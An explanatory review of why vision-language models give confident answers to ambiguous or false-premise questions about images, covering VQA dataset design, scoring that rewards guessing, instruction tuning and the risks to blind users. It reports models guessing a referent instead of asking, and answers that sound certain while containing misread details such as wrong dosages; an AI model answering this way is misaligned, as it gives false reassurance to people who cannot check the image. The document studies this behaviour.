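# Confident answers to ill-posed questions about images: how visual question answering models fail when the referent is unclear

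## What makes a question about an image ill-posed?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. For example, a user might submit a photo of a street and ask "What color is the bus?", and the system would answer "red". Most current VQA systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Both blind and sighted people use them through phone apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, in smart glasses and on the web.

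Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, give the example of a photo of three pill bottles with the question "What is the medicine?" Suppose the bottles hold ibuprofen, an antihistamine and a blood-pressure drug. The referent of a phrase is the object or person it refers to, and here "the medicine" has three possible referents. A model that replies "The medicine is ibuprofen" may have read the label correctly even though the asker meant another bottle. Vision-language models often reply this way. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, describe them as defaulting to a single interpretation and giving firm answers on too little visual evidence.

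A question of this sort is ill-posed, meaning that its wording and the image together do not fix exactly one answer.

### What "the" takes for granted

Much of the trouble sits in the word "the". Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the", strictly used, "involves uniqueness". On Russell's analysis a sentence of the form "The F is G" makes three claims at once: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and that thing is G. In symbols:

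∃x (Fx & ∀y (Fy → x = y) & Gx)

If F is "medicine" and G is "ibuprofen", the three bottles make the claim of uniqueness false, so the whole sentence is false even though one bottle holds ibuprofen. The philosopher P. F. Strawson disagreed in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), Strawson held that someone who talks about "the present king of France" presupposes, or takes for granted without stating, that there is one. In his view, if there is no such king, the remark is neither true nor false.

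Strawson's version suits questions better, because a question isn't a statement that could be false. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) applied it to systems that answer questions from text in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*. They treat "the" as presupposing that exactly one thing fits the phrase in context, and they note that linguists still dispute the details. "What is the medicine?" therefore presupposes something false about the photo, which the asker may not realize.

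People use "the" more loosely than this. Russell conceded that people call a man "the son of So-and-so" even if he has brothers. Coppock (2022) gives the example "take the elevator" and a subtler one, "the rabbit in the hat", which works with several hats in view as long as only one has a rabbit in it. "What is the medicine in the box?" is likewise a well-posed question about a shelf with four boxes if three are empty. Counting the objects that match a noun is therefore a poor test for ambiguity.

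Context normally supplies what the words leave out. Someone who says "the table is covered with books" doesn't mean that the world contains only one table. Philosophers have proposed that the hearer silently completes the phrase ("the table over there") or narrows the range of things under discussion. The standing objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also records, is that the words don't determine which completion is right. In conversation, cues such as pointing can settle it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who asks "What is this?" while pointing at a pomegranate. A VLM that receives one photo and one line of text can't tell where the asker is pointing unless the photo shows it, and it may not receive the earlier conversation either, as Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) point out in *RACQUET*. The same words about the same three bottles would be clear if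 the photo showed the asker's hand touching the one on the left.

### Three ways to go wrong

A question has referential ambiguity, which Chen and colleagues call focus ambiguity, when a phrase in it fits several objects in the image. They manually reviewed 265 ambiguous questions to find the causes. In 61.5% of them, the phrase could refer to several things of the same kind, such as two mirrors for "What is next to the mirror?" In 31%, it could refer to things of different kinds, usually because the wording was as vague as "What is this?"

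Whether a noun is singular or plural affects whether a question is ambiguous. "What color is the kite?" implies that there is only one kite, whereas "What color are the kites?" allows for more. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 23.8% of the unambiguous questions contained a plural noun, compared with 4.7% of the ambiguous ones. On one standard account of plurals, "the medicines" refers to all the medicines in the domain of discourse, so for a photo of three medicine bottles, "What are the medicines?" covers all three and the answerer does not have to choose one.

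A question has unstated scope when it does not say which range of objects it covers. Someone asking about medicines in a photo of a shelf may mean only those in the photo or all those on the shelf, most of which lies outside the frame. A similar problem arises when the object is clear but the kind of answer is not. "How big can this plant become?" could call for a height or a diameter. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two test sets whose questions need outside knowledge as well as the image, and judged 59% of the questions in one and 47% in the other ambiguous because they left out an attribute, a time or a place. Those questions came largely from templates and automatic conversion, so the percentages do not show how often people leave out such details.

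A question can also have a false premise, meaning that it assumes something untrue of the image. The plainest case is "Where is the thermometer?" asked about a photo with no thermometer, and *PVFH-Bench* (2026) covers spatial questions of this type. Here Russell's claim of existence fails, whereas the three bottles violated his claim of uniqueness. Premises can be false in other ways too. Kim and colleagues found in January 2021 that Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison, although giving any name implies that a linguist invented it.

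An ill-posed question is different from one that is clear but hard. Suppose a photo shows one medicine bottle with its label out of focus. "What is the medicine?" has one referent and one right answer, but the photo doesn't show the answer. Asking which bottle the user means would be pointless, because the user needs to take a sharper photo. The distinction is less clear when the missing fact lies outside the image. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) discusses the question of whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where the photographer was. It classes this question as under-specified because the image and question are each clear but still allow more than one answer. One could also say that the photo has a single true date and the model lacks a fact. Either way, asking the user a question helps, but it would not help with a blurred label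 that the user cannot read either.

Systems that can only label a question "unanswerable" do not distinguish between these problems. Kim and colleagues examined 100 such questions from a large text collection and traced 30% to a presupposition that the source document did not support, 9% to an unresolved reference ("what kind of vw jetta do i have") and 6% to retrieval of the wrong page, each of which calls for a different reply.

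### When ambiguity does no harm

Suppose an image shows three red buses at a junction. "What color is the bus?" could refer to any of them, but the ambiguity is harmless because "red" is correct for all three. If one bus is blue, as in an example from Testoni and colleagues, the answer may be wrong for the bus the asker meant.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, define a question as ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, call a question ambiguous when it admits more than one correct answer, and they treat two ways of spelling out the question as equivalent when they yield the same answer. If an image shows one blue bus and two red ones, "What color is the bus?" has three possible referents but only two answers. Cao and colleagues train a model on this principle,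 rewarding it for a clarifying question when the user's response changes the final answer and penalizing it when the response does not.

Chen and colleagues instead label a question ambiguous whenever its wording could refer to more than one region of the image, even if the answer would be the same for each. By this definition, "What color is the bus?" is ambiguous when the image shows three red buses. This is reasonable for locating what a question is about, but the answer-based definition is better for deciding whether to ask the user for clarification. Under that definition, whether an unclear phrase is harmless depends on the particular question and image. If all three bottles in an image hold ibuprofen, "What is the medicine?" has one answer, but "When does the medicine expire?" may have several.

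Tang and colleagues say that ambiguity also depends on the model. They argue that a model that knows only one of the valid answers has no alternative it could usefully act on. This fits the trivia questions they study better than photographs, because a VLM may be able to read only one of three bottles' labels but still see, and report, that there are three bottles.

### What a good reply looks like

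Testoni and colleagues describe two friends, Anne and Bob, at a busy junction. Bob spots a vintage bus in the distance and asks, "Where's the bus headed?" Anne could ask which bus he means, guess from knowing Bob that he means the vintage one, or read out the destinations of all the buses she can see. The worrying reply would be to glance at any one of the buses and name its destination.

A model is right to infer the referent when context makes one candidate far more likely than the rest. If the image shows a hot dog and little else, a direct answer to "What toppings are on this?" is better than a careful one; Riedler and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which a speaker should not give more information than the exchange requires. Where some doubt remains, the model can name its choice ("The bottle in front is ibuprofen") so that the asker can object.

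Enumeration means giving an answer for each plausible referent: ibuprofen on the left, the antihistamine in the middle, the blood-pressure drug on the right. It saves a round of conversation and suits short lists. Clarification means asking which object or scope the user has in mind, and it suits long lists. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) proposes listing answers when there are two or three plausible readings and asking when there are many. To test this rule, three people chose a strategy for each of 200 examples. The majority agreed with the rule in 98 of the 100 cases that called for a direct answer, but in only 32 of the 50 where it prescribed a list and 32 of the 50 where it prescribed a question. Much of the disagreement was over images with three or four candidates, so either reply would do for the three medicine bottles.

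*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a text conversation by giving 1 for arriving at what the user meant and 0 for missing it, then deducting points for the assistant's words and for useless questions. Under this scheme, if each of the three bottles is equally likely to be the one meant, a guess scores 1/3 on average. Asking and then answering correctly scores 1 minus the deduction for the exchange, so asking scores higher unless that deduction is more than 2/3. If context makes one bottle 95% likely, asking scores higher only when the deduction is less than 0.05. The scheme treats a wrong answer as no worse than none, which is too lenient for medicines, and any extra penalty for error would strengthen the case for asking.

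A question with a false premise needs a different kind of reply, because there is no referent to list or choose. The useful reply denies the premise, such as "There is no thermometer in this photo." Kim and colleagues had five people compare replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. The raters preferred explanations that named the failed presupposition to replies that only said the question was unanswerable. Declining to answer is best kept for cases like the blurred label, and even then the model should give the reason so that the asker knows to take another photo.

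### False reassurance

A confident answer to an ill-posed question can give false reassurance, leading the asker to think something is settled when the question left it open. This can happen even when the answer is true of something in the image. If there are three medicine bottles on a table and one contains ibuprofen, "The medicine is ibuprofen" is true of that bottle, but someone who cannot see the other two has no reason to ask again.

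"Confident" can mean several things here. It may describe the tone of an answer that doesn't say "probably" or mention the other bottles in the image. Because tone is a matter of wording, a model can sound confident whatever its internal probabilities are.

It may also refer to a probability that the model states, say 95%. The number is only as good as the event it describes. If 95% is the chance that the model has read the ibuprofen label correctly, the chance that it has answered the asker's question is a different quantity:

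P(answer is right) = Σ P(bottle b is the one meant) × P(answer is right for b)

If each of the three bottles is equally likely to be the one meant and each holds a different drug, the sum over the bottles is 1/3 × 0.95, or about 0.32. If all three hold ibuprofen and the model reads each one equally reliably, the sum is 0.95 again, and the ambiguity is harmless, as it was with the red buses.

Confidence may also mean agreement among repeated samples, measured by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work on text that detects ambiguity from the spread of sampled answers. This method depends on the samples reflecting different readings of the question. A model that always picks the largest bottle will answer "ibuprofen" all ten times, but this agreement shows only that it keeps choosing the same bottle.

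## Why do models trained on one-answer questions always answer?

The habit of answering goes back at least to the dataset that gave visual question answering its name. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions about photographs and clip-art scenes and some ten million answers, and ran a public contest on them. A second version, from 2017, pairs each question with two images that call for different answers and contains 1.1 million questions, according to the VQA website. The way people wrote, answered and scored these questions left no place for a reply such as "Which one?"

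### Ten strangers and a best guess

Agrawal and colleagues took their photographs from COCO, a collection whose makers had looked for pictures containing several objects. Such pictures lead to varied questions, but they are also more likely to contain more than one thing that fits a phrase like "the bus".

Paid online workers wrote three questions for each image. Their instructions described a smart robot and told them to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer by looking at the scene. The workers could therefore see the picture and didn't need the answer, unlike someone who wants to know which of three bottles to take a pill from.

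Ten other workers then answered each question, with no way to check what its writer had meant. Their instructions were to write a brief phrase, avoid conversational language and answer as most other people would. They were to give their best guess if they didn't know the answer, and to try even if the question made no sense. Agrawal and colleagues warned that they would reject work that ignored these rules. Typing "which bus?" when the image showed two buses would have broken several of them.

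The form did let workers click "no", "maybe" or "yes" to say whether they thought they had answered correctly, but the scoring formula does not use these clicks. When Agrawal and colleagues used them to remove doubtful answers from the training data, their best model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Workers very rarely expressed doubt in the answer itself. "Yes" makes up 22.8% of the answers about photographs, while "unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together make up about 0.14%.

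### What the score rewards

A system's answer earns

accuracy = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so agreement with three workers is enough for full marks. The match has to be exact, apart from some tidying up. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the scoring program puts everything in lower case, strips articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits. Agrawal and colleagues decided against looser measures of similarity because these often group words such as "left" and "right" together.

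The researchers also score people on the same scale by comparing each worker's answer with those of the other nine. To keep the comparison fair, they score a machine's answer against every set of nine workers out of the ten and take the average. If three workers gave the machine's answer, three of the ten sets leave one of them out and yield 2/3, while the other seven yield 1, for an average of 0.9. An answer that two workers gave earns 0.6, and an answer that one worker gave earns 0.3.

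Consider a photo of one red bus and one blue bus, with the question "What color is the bus?" If six workers write "red" and four write "blue", every set of nine answers contains at least five reds and three blues. Three matches are enough for a score of 1, so both answers get full marks. "Which bus?" and "one red, one blue" score 0 because nobody wrote them, although the second is the most informative of the four replies.

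Agrawal and colleagues wanted the formula to credit any of several fair answers to a question, such as "white", "tan" and "off-white". But it treats disagreement about which bus the question means in the same way as disagreement about what to call a colour, so the score doesn't show when workers are describing different objects. Agrawal and colleagues were aware that some questions might be ambiguous, and mention it in explaining why people score about 15 points higher on some questions when they can pick from a list of options than when they have to write their own answer.

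Suppose the asker means object i with probability p_i, each object calls for a different answer, and the stored answer is the one for the object the asker meant. A system that answers for object i then has an expected score of p_i, so it does best by answering for the likeliest object, for an expected score of p_max, the largest of these probabilities. Asking which object is meant scores 0 because, unlike in the scheme of Ta and colleagues, the first reply ends the exchange, and the system can't use the clarification to answer. Since p_max is always above 0, a system that maximizes its expected score never asks, however many candidates there are.

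The actual VQA formula rewards guesses even more. Suppose each of the ten workers picks one of the three medicine bottles at random and writes down the drug it holds. The answer "ibuprofen" then has an expected score of about 0.82, although the chance that ibuprofen is in the bottle the asker meant is only 1/3. A developer going by the score would think the system was doing well on such questions.

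### Choosing from a list

The early systems could not have asked a clarifying question even if doing so had been rewarded. The best model of Agrawal and colleagues passed the image through one neural network and the question through another, merged the results, and assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. It then returned the most probable one. Those 1,000 answers covered about 83% of what the workers had written. The model could return a clarifying question such as "Which bus?" only if that question was on the list, and none of the 250 most frequent answers is a question. "Don't know" is among those 250, so the model could in principle decline to answer.

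*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that won the 2017 contest, which chose from 3,129 answers. Earlier systems typically assigned the answers probabilities that summed to 1. This one gave each answer its own score between 0 and 1 and was trained to predict the accuracy implied by the human answers. For the two buses, the training target would be 1 for "red" and 1 for "blue". Teney and colleagues name ambiguous questions as one source of multiple answers. They also kept the roughly 7% of training questions that had no correct answer on the list, which trained the system to give every answer a low score on those questions.

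A system trained like this could give high scores to two answers, or low scores to all of them. But the contest's results format allowed only one answer per question, so the system reported its highest-scoring answer, even if the runner-up scored almost as well or every score was low.

### Every example called for an answer

Vision-language models write free text, so the fixed list can't explain why they keep answering. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on the list. It starts from an observation in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) that a model asked "What color is the horse?" about an image with no horse can answer "brown" with very high confidence. Davis points out that in most VQA datasets, every question is relevant to its image and answerable from it. A system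 trained on such a dataset always answers because answering was right in every example it learned from.

He also puts the point formally. Training produces a function Φ(x, y) that rates how good an output y is for an input x. In use, the system returns

argmax over y in O of Φ(x, y)

that is, whichever output in its repertoire O gets the highest rating. Something always comes top, even for an input that makes no sense. Davis's example is a chess program that receives a board on which one player has several kings. The rules of chess don't cover this position, but the program's repertoire consists of moves, so it returns a move.

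In the older systems, O contained no clarifying questions. A VLM can write freely, so its O contains nearly any sentence, including "Which bus do you mean?" and "There is no horse in this picture." Whether such a sentence ranks first now depends on Φ, and therefore on training.

Davis was writing about questions that have no answer, and none of his thirteen categories covers questions that fit several objects. His argument applies to these too, if anything more strongly. A system that answers "brown" when asked about a missing horse was probably never trained on such a question, because the training data contain few questions about missing objects. The VQA data do contain ambiguous questions, like the one about the two buses, but they list colours or names as the correct answers, so models trained on them learn the wrong reply.

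Some later datasets let workers mark a question as unanswerable, but not ask for clarification. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) used photos and questions from blind people and let workers answer "Unanswerable" or "Unsuitable Image". *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) gave workers an "unanswerable" box to tick for ambiguous questions but suggested that they use it sparingly. *A-OKVQA* (2022), a set of questions that need outside knowledge, dropped any question on which a second worker disagreed with the stored answer. Kafle and colleagues recommended letting systems output "I don't know", but also testing them only on questions with unambiguous answers. Such testing gives cleaner scores but removes the cases that could show whether a system asks for clarification when it should.

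Davis cautions that a system that says "brown" may understand horses and colours perfectly well and lack only the ability to handle a faulty question. He notes that schoolchildren often guess at trick questions when they aren't expecting them.

### How the old answers reached new models

VLMs learned from the question-and-answer pairs during visual instruction tuning, which trains a model on images paired with a request and a suitable reply. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for LLaVA-1.5, a well-known open model. Its predecessor had learned from conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object locations, without seeing the images. The predecessor conversed well but did badly on tests that require one-word answers. Adding the second version of the VQA dataset to its training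 raised its score on MME, a test of yes/no questions, from 809.6 to 1,197.0.

Training on short answers could also make a model terse when the user wanted detail. Liu and colleagues give the example of InstructBLIP, an earlier model, which replied "yes" when a user asked whether a picture was unusual and told it to explain in detail. To teach their model to be terse only on request, they ended each short-answer question in the training data with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." This raised the MME score again, to 1,323.8.

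The added sentence affects how long the reply is, but it doesn't help the model distinguish clear questions from unclear ones. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is what colour shirt the man is wearing. The model replies "Yellow" with the sentence and "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." without it. If the picture had shown two men, either reply would have described only one of them.

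Brief formats also dominated LLaVA-1.5's visual training data. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) sorts the data by type of answer and finds that open-ended conversation makes up about a quarter. The rest consists of one-word or one-phrase answers, multiple-choice questions, short captions and object-location tasks. The multiple-choice part includes *A-OKVQA*, with an instruction to reply with the letter of an option. These questions again limit the model to a fixed list of answers, with a handful of entries instead of thousands.

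More recent training sets are larger, but they draw on similar material. *FineVision* (2025) combines more than 200 public datasets for training open VLMs and converts them all into a chat format. Language models did part of the conversion, and human reviewers checked samples to confirm that the original annotations had carried over faithfully. A question with one stored answer still has one answer in a chat format, unless someone writes a clarifying exchange for it. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) state in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* that most VLMs still learn mainly to answer and not to ask, but this is a premise of their work and they did not measure it. In 2026 Jang and Kim similarly described the existing tests as consisting mainly of clear questions. Open models are therefore probably still trained on the assumption that a question has one answer. OpenAI and Google do not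 publish the training data of their leading models, so evidence about those models has to come from their behaviour.

### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may keep models answering every question even where the training data do not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make up facts partly because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including a request for clarification.

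Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice with the same argument as in the bus example, replacing "Which bus?" with "I don't know". They imagine a model that never makes things up and admits when it is unsure. A second model, identical except that it always guesses when unsure, gets a higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use strict right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may earn less than a fair answer containing invented facts.

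Kalai and colleagues consider a model that doesn't know a fact, such as somebody's birthday. In the bus example, the model may see both colours perfectly but not know which bus the user is asking about. Kalai and colleagues set such cases aside. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model talks about cellphones, their definition doesn't count the reply as an error, because nothing in the question shows what the user meant. Their account of where false statements come from therefore doesn't cover ambiguous questions. The scoring argument does, because it requires only that an answer might match the key and that a clarifying question can't.

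The weaker part of this explanation is the claim that the scoring shapes the model. Teney and colleagues trained their system to predict the accuracy values that the contest would use, so the scoring shaped it directly. A modern VLM learns from example replies and from judgements about which of two replies is better, and its developers run the benchmarks afterwards. Kalai and colleagues say only that optimizing for such tests "may" encourage made-up answers. They want the main benchmarks to deduct points for errors, because they think a few extra honesty tests won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

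### Models that can ask but rarely do

If one-answer training made answering the default, a VLM should be able to ask a clarifying question but seldom do so unprompted, and new examples should change its behaviour. Jang and Kim's results fit this fairly well. Their test includes 900 questions about crowded images for which they consider a clarifying question the right reply. GPT-5 asked one in 7 cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8. Both were leading models of 2025, and neither was limited to a fixed list of answers.

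Jang and Kim then told the models that they could answer directly, infer the object from context, list the possibilities or ask, depending on how ambiguous the question was. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, went from asking in 0.9% of the cases that called for a question to 46.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.9% to 30.1%. For these two models at least, much of the failure to ask was default behavior that an instruction could change. The same instruction made GPT-5 far better at inferring an obvious referent and saying so, but it still asked in only 4.8% of the cases that called for a question, which suggests that telling a model it can ask isn't enough to make it identify the pictures that require it.

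Further training had a larger effect. Jang and Kim trained two small open models on fewer than 3,000 examples of suitable replies, then briefly rewarded them for choosing the right kind of reply on 60 more. The share of cases in which the models asked for clarification rose from under 2% to 86% and 78%. Since so few examples changed their behavior, the cause is unlikely to be a basic limit on what the models can see or say. This supports Davis's view that the models have not learned how to handle such questions.

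Some models don't always answer, however. On the test that Jian and colleagues built, GPT-4V asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4o on 44%. These figures don't show that models have since become less willing to ask, because the two tests differ a good deal. Jian and colleagues created their questions by making clear ones ambiguous, and some contain misspellings, which may be easier to notice than a second bus in the image.

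Training on preferences can make a model more or less likely to answer an ambiguous question directly. Jian and colleagues first trained LLaVA-1.5 on example dialogues and then on pairs of replies. For an ambiguous question, the preferred reply was a clarifying question rather than a direct answer, and for a clear question it was the reverse. After this second stage, the larger version of the model asked for clarification on 54% of ambiguous questions, up from 45%. The same method would make direct answers more likely if the people who compare replies for a commercial developer tend to favour immediate answers. That seems plausible, since a rater may well find "red" more helpful than "Which bus?", but none of these studies measured what such raters choose.

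Alternatively, developers may have trained their models to ask fewer questions because they thought people dislike an assistant that keeps asking. Such a model would also answer by default and ask more often when told that it could. Retraining a finished model can show that this default can change, but not where it came from. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the one-answer data and compare how often they ask.

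## Who asks ill-posed questions, and what follows from a wrong reply?

How much this habit of answering matters depends on who is asking and what they do next. The best-known record of questions from people who needed the answers comes from VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011. Blind users took a photo, recorded a spoken question about it and received a reply from online workers or from contacts on services such as Facebook and Twitter. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari and colleagues started with the 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share, discarded recordings with no usable question and anything private, and published 31,173.

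Unlike the paid workers who invented questions to stump a robot, the people who asked these questions wanted to know the answers, and they couldn't see whether the object was in the frame. Some recordings start late or stop early, so one question comes out as "oven set to thanks?" Most questions begin with "what", which does little to narrow the possible answers.

Ten workers then answered each question afresh for the dataset and judged about 28% unanswerable. Some of these questions came with photos too dark or blurred to read. Others falsely assumed that an object, such as a milk carton, was in the picture, which is an unusual kind of false premise because the object does exist. Questions with several possible referents probably make up little of the 28%, because a worker who sees three bottles can name one.

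The dataset also lacks many of the photos where mistaking the referent would be most dangerous. Gurari and colleagues removed images that could identify a person, such as those showing prescriptions or financial statements, so they would have removed a photo of three prescription bottles.

### Why ten people give different answers

The dataset doesn't record which object the asker had in mind, so researchers have looked for ambiguity in the answers instead. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) studied 44,955 questions whose ten answers were not all identical. Two-thirds came from VizWiz and the rest from VQAv2, the second version of the VQA dataset. Five workers saw each question with its image and answers, and ticked every reason that could explain the differences. A reason counted if at least two workers chose it.

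The workers could pick from nine reasons. Six concern the question and the image: a poor photo, an answer that the photo doesn't show, no proper question, a question that takes expertise or too much effort, an ambiguous question, or a request for an opinion. The other three concern the answers, which may use synonyms, differ in level of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") or come from careless workers. Ambiguity was the most common reason, applying to 81.3% of the questions, followed by level of detail at 72.9% and synonyms at 68.3%. Carelessness applied to about 1%. The two sources differed most on poor photos, which affected 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of those from VQAv2.

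Not all of the four in five questions labelled ambiguous have an unclear referent, because Bhattacharya and colleagues call a question ambiguous if it has more than one valid interpretation of any kind. In one of their examples, workers answered "Where are the baby elephants?" with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", which are all about the same elephants. The three most common labels also add up to more than 220%, so they fall largely on the same questions, and a worker who saw "round" next to "circular" may well have ticked "ambiguous" too.

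Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2023), in *VQA Therapy*, made a more direct test by asking whether different answers rest on different parts of the image. They kept questions with at least two answers that each had the support of two or more of the original ten workers. For every answer, two new workers outlined the part of the image that supported it. To compare the outlines A and B of two answers, the researchers computed

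overlap = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

which is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't touch. They treated anything above 0.9 as the same region. By this measure, 15.7% of the final 5,825 questions had answers that rested on different regions. The share was 22% for VizWiz and 7% for VQAv2. For the large majority, then, people were looking at the same thing and describing it differently.

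Even 15.7% is probably too high an estimate of unclear referents in this set. Two outlines can fall short of 0.9 because one person outlined a whole packet of crisps and another only the brand name on it. Outlines of two bottles standing side by side normally wouldn't overlap at all, and only 99 of the 5,825 questions (1.7%) had a pair of answers like that.

However, the method discards some questions that have an unclear referent. Chen, Anjum and Gurari dropped any answer for which the two workers' outlines differed substantially, and any answer that needed more than one outline. For example, if a photo shows two red buses, one worker may outline the left bus to support "red" and the other the right one.

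### Counting unclear referents

In their 2025 work on focus ambiguity, Chen and colleagues checked 4,440 questions from the *VQA Therapy* collection for phrases that could refer to several regions of the image. They found such phrases in 165 questions, or 3.7%. One author labelled the questions over about three weeks and discussed the hard cases with the others. Two more authors checked the 330 examples, half of them ambiguous, for which the team went on to draw outlines. The other 4,110 questions, which the first labeller had marked as clear, did not get the same check, so the count may be somewhat low.

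The result shows that disagreement is a poor measure of referential ambiguity. Of the same 4,440 questions, 648 had answers based on different regions of the image. Only 165 of the 4,440 were ambiguous, so at least 483 of the 648, about three-quarters, had a clear referent. For example, "What is above the mirror?" can have several right answers even when there is only one mirror, because more than one thing may hang above it.

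Looking for disagreement among answers also misses some ambiguous questions. Suppose a photo shows three medicine bottles and all ten workers name the drug in the largest. Both Bhattacharya and colleagues and Chen, Anjum and Gurari would have left the question out, since they kept only questions with differing answers. Such agreement hints at what a sighted asker meant, because the asker may have had the same prominent bottle in mind, but a blind asker may not know which bottle is most prominent in the photo.

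For the same reason, 3.7% is not the rate at which people ask ambiguous questions. Selecting for disagreement probably raises the figure, while dropping answers with unclear outlines lowers it, and nobody has measured the net effect. The full collection of Chen and colleagues doesn't provide a rate either. About 44% of its 5,500 questions are ambiguous, but only because the researchers wanted a roughly even split.

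The causes of ambiguity differ by source, and those differences are more informative than the total. Chen and colleagues took 265 questions from VQAv2, VizWiz and PACO and sorted them by cause. PACO is a set of photos with outlined objects, for which they had workers deliberately write or choose ambiguous questions.

| Source of the question | Several things of the same kind | Things of different kinds | Other causes | Total |
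|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 77 | 9 | 5 | 91 |
| VizWiz | 3 | 66 | 5 | 74 |
| PACO | 83 | 9 | 8 | 100 |
| All | 163 | 84 | 18 | 265 |

The overall figure of 61.5% for questions that are ambiguous between several things of one kind therefore describes sighted people's questions. A person who can see the picture writes "the mirror" and either doesn't notice that there are two or uses the ambiguity on purpose. Among the VizWiz questions, 89% were ambiguous between things of different kinds, such as a bottle, a box and a table.

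A useful clarifying question depends on whether the asker can see the image. "Which mirror?" may be enough for someone who can see both mirrors. Someone who asks "What is this?" without seeing the photo needs to hear the candidates, as in "Do you mean the bottle or the box behind it?" A system can't tell from the words alone whether the referent is unclear. In *VQA Therapy*, "What is this?" was the most frequent VizWiz question both among those whose answers shared one region and among those whose answers did not.

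### Questions to a conversational app

The VizWiz users sent one photo and one question, whereas Be My AI describes the photo at length before taking questions. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI in a laboratory session and then for ten days in everyday life, with 418 interactions in all. Requests to identify an object made up 8.79% of the everyday interactions, compared with 44% of an earlier sample of 495 VizWiz questions. The researchers think the opening description often answers "What is this?" before anyone asks.

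Conversation also lets people send more photos, which made 10.44% of questions in the everyday interactions answerable, while another 5.49% stayed unanswerable. In *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found the answer visible in 90% of 13,413 short videos that visually impaired volunteers had recorded with a spoken question. The volunteers were following instructions to film for a dataset, so the 90% doesn't measure ordinary use. Still, the spread of these figures shows that the share of faulty questions depends heavily on the app and on how researchers collect the questions, so the 28% from VizWiz is a poor guide to what people using Be My AI ask today.

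An opening description can prevent an ambiguous question. One participant learned from it that her sofa had several decorative pillows, and then asked, in the plural, what colour the pillows were. Others made the referent clear themselves. A man looking for hand sanitizer that was next to a similar bottle told the app that the sanitizer had the blue cap. A woman said her next photo would show her touching a bottle, which gives the model the pointing gesture that a typed question lacks.

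These tactics require some knowledge of the scene. One method the researchers taught in the laboratory was to describe an object by its appearance. Nearly all participants said they would use it again, but it appeared in only 6.61% of the everyday interactions. One woman did not know what her own keychain looked like. If an app has mentioned only one bottle, the user has no reason to say which bottle she means.

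### Trusting an answer without seeing the alternatives

When a model answers "The bus is red" about an image with two buses, a blind person cannot check the image, as a sighted person could, to find the second bus and notice the mistake.

Studies of blind users' trust mostly concern answers that don't fit anything in the image, so they are only indirect evidence about unclear referents. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) had blind and sighted people rate answers to VizWiz questions. The blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than the sighted raters did. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision people who accepted an object recogniser's output were almost as certain of it when it was wrong as when it was right.

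The most complete evidence on everyday use comes from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026). They gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks and analysed 626 questions they asked about their photos. The app answered 22.2% of the questions wrongly, about twice the 10.8% it declined to answer. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

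That trust had some basis, since the app's opening descriptions were very accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But users who find these descriptions reliable get no warning that answers to later questions are worse. When participants asked about text or graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained something made up or misread, often a small detail, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Wording affects trust as well. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind participants to point out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. One participant considered a description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although that description was among those with the most factual errors.

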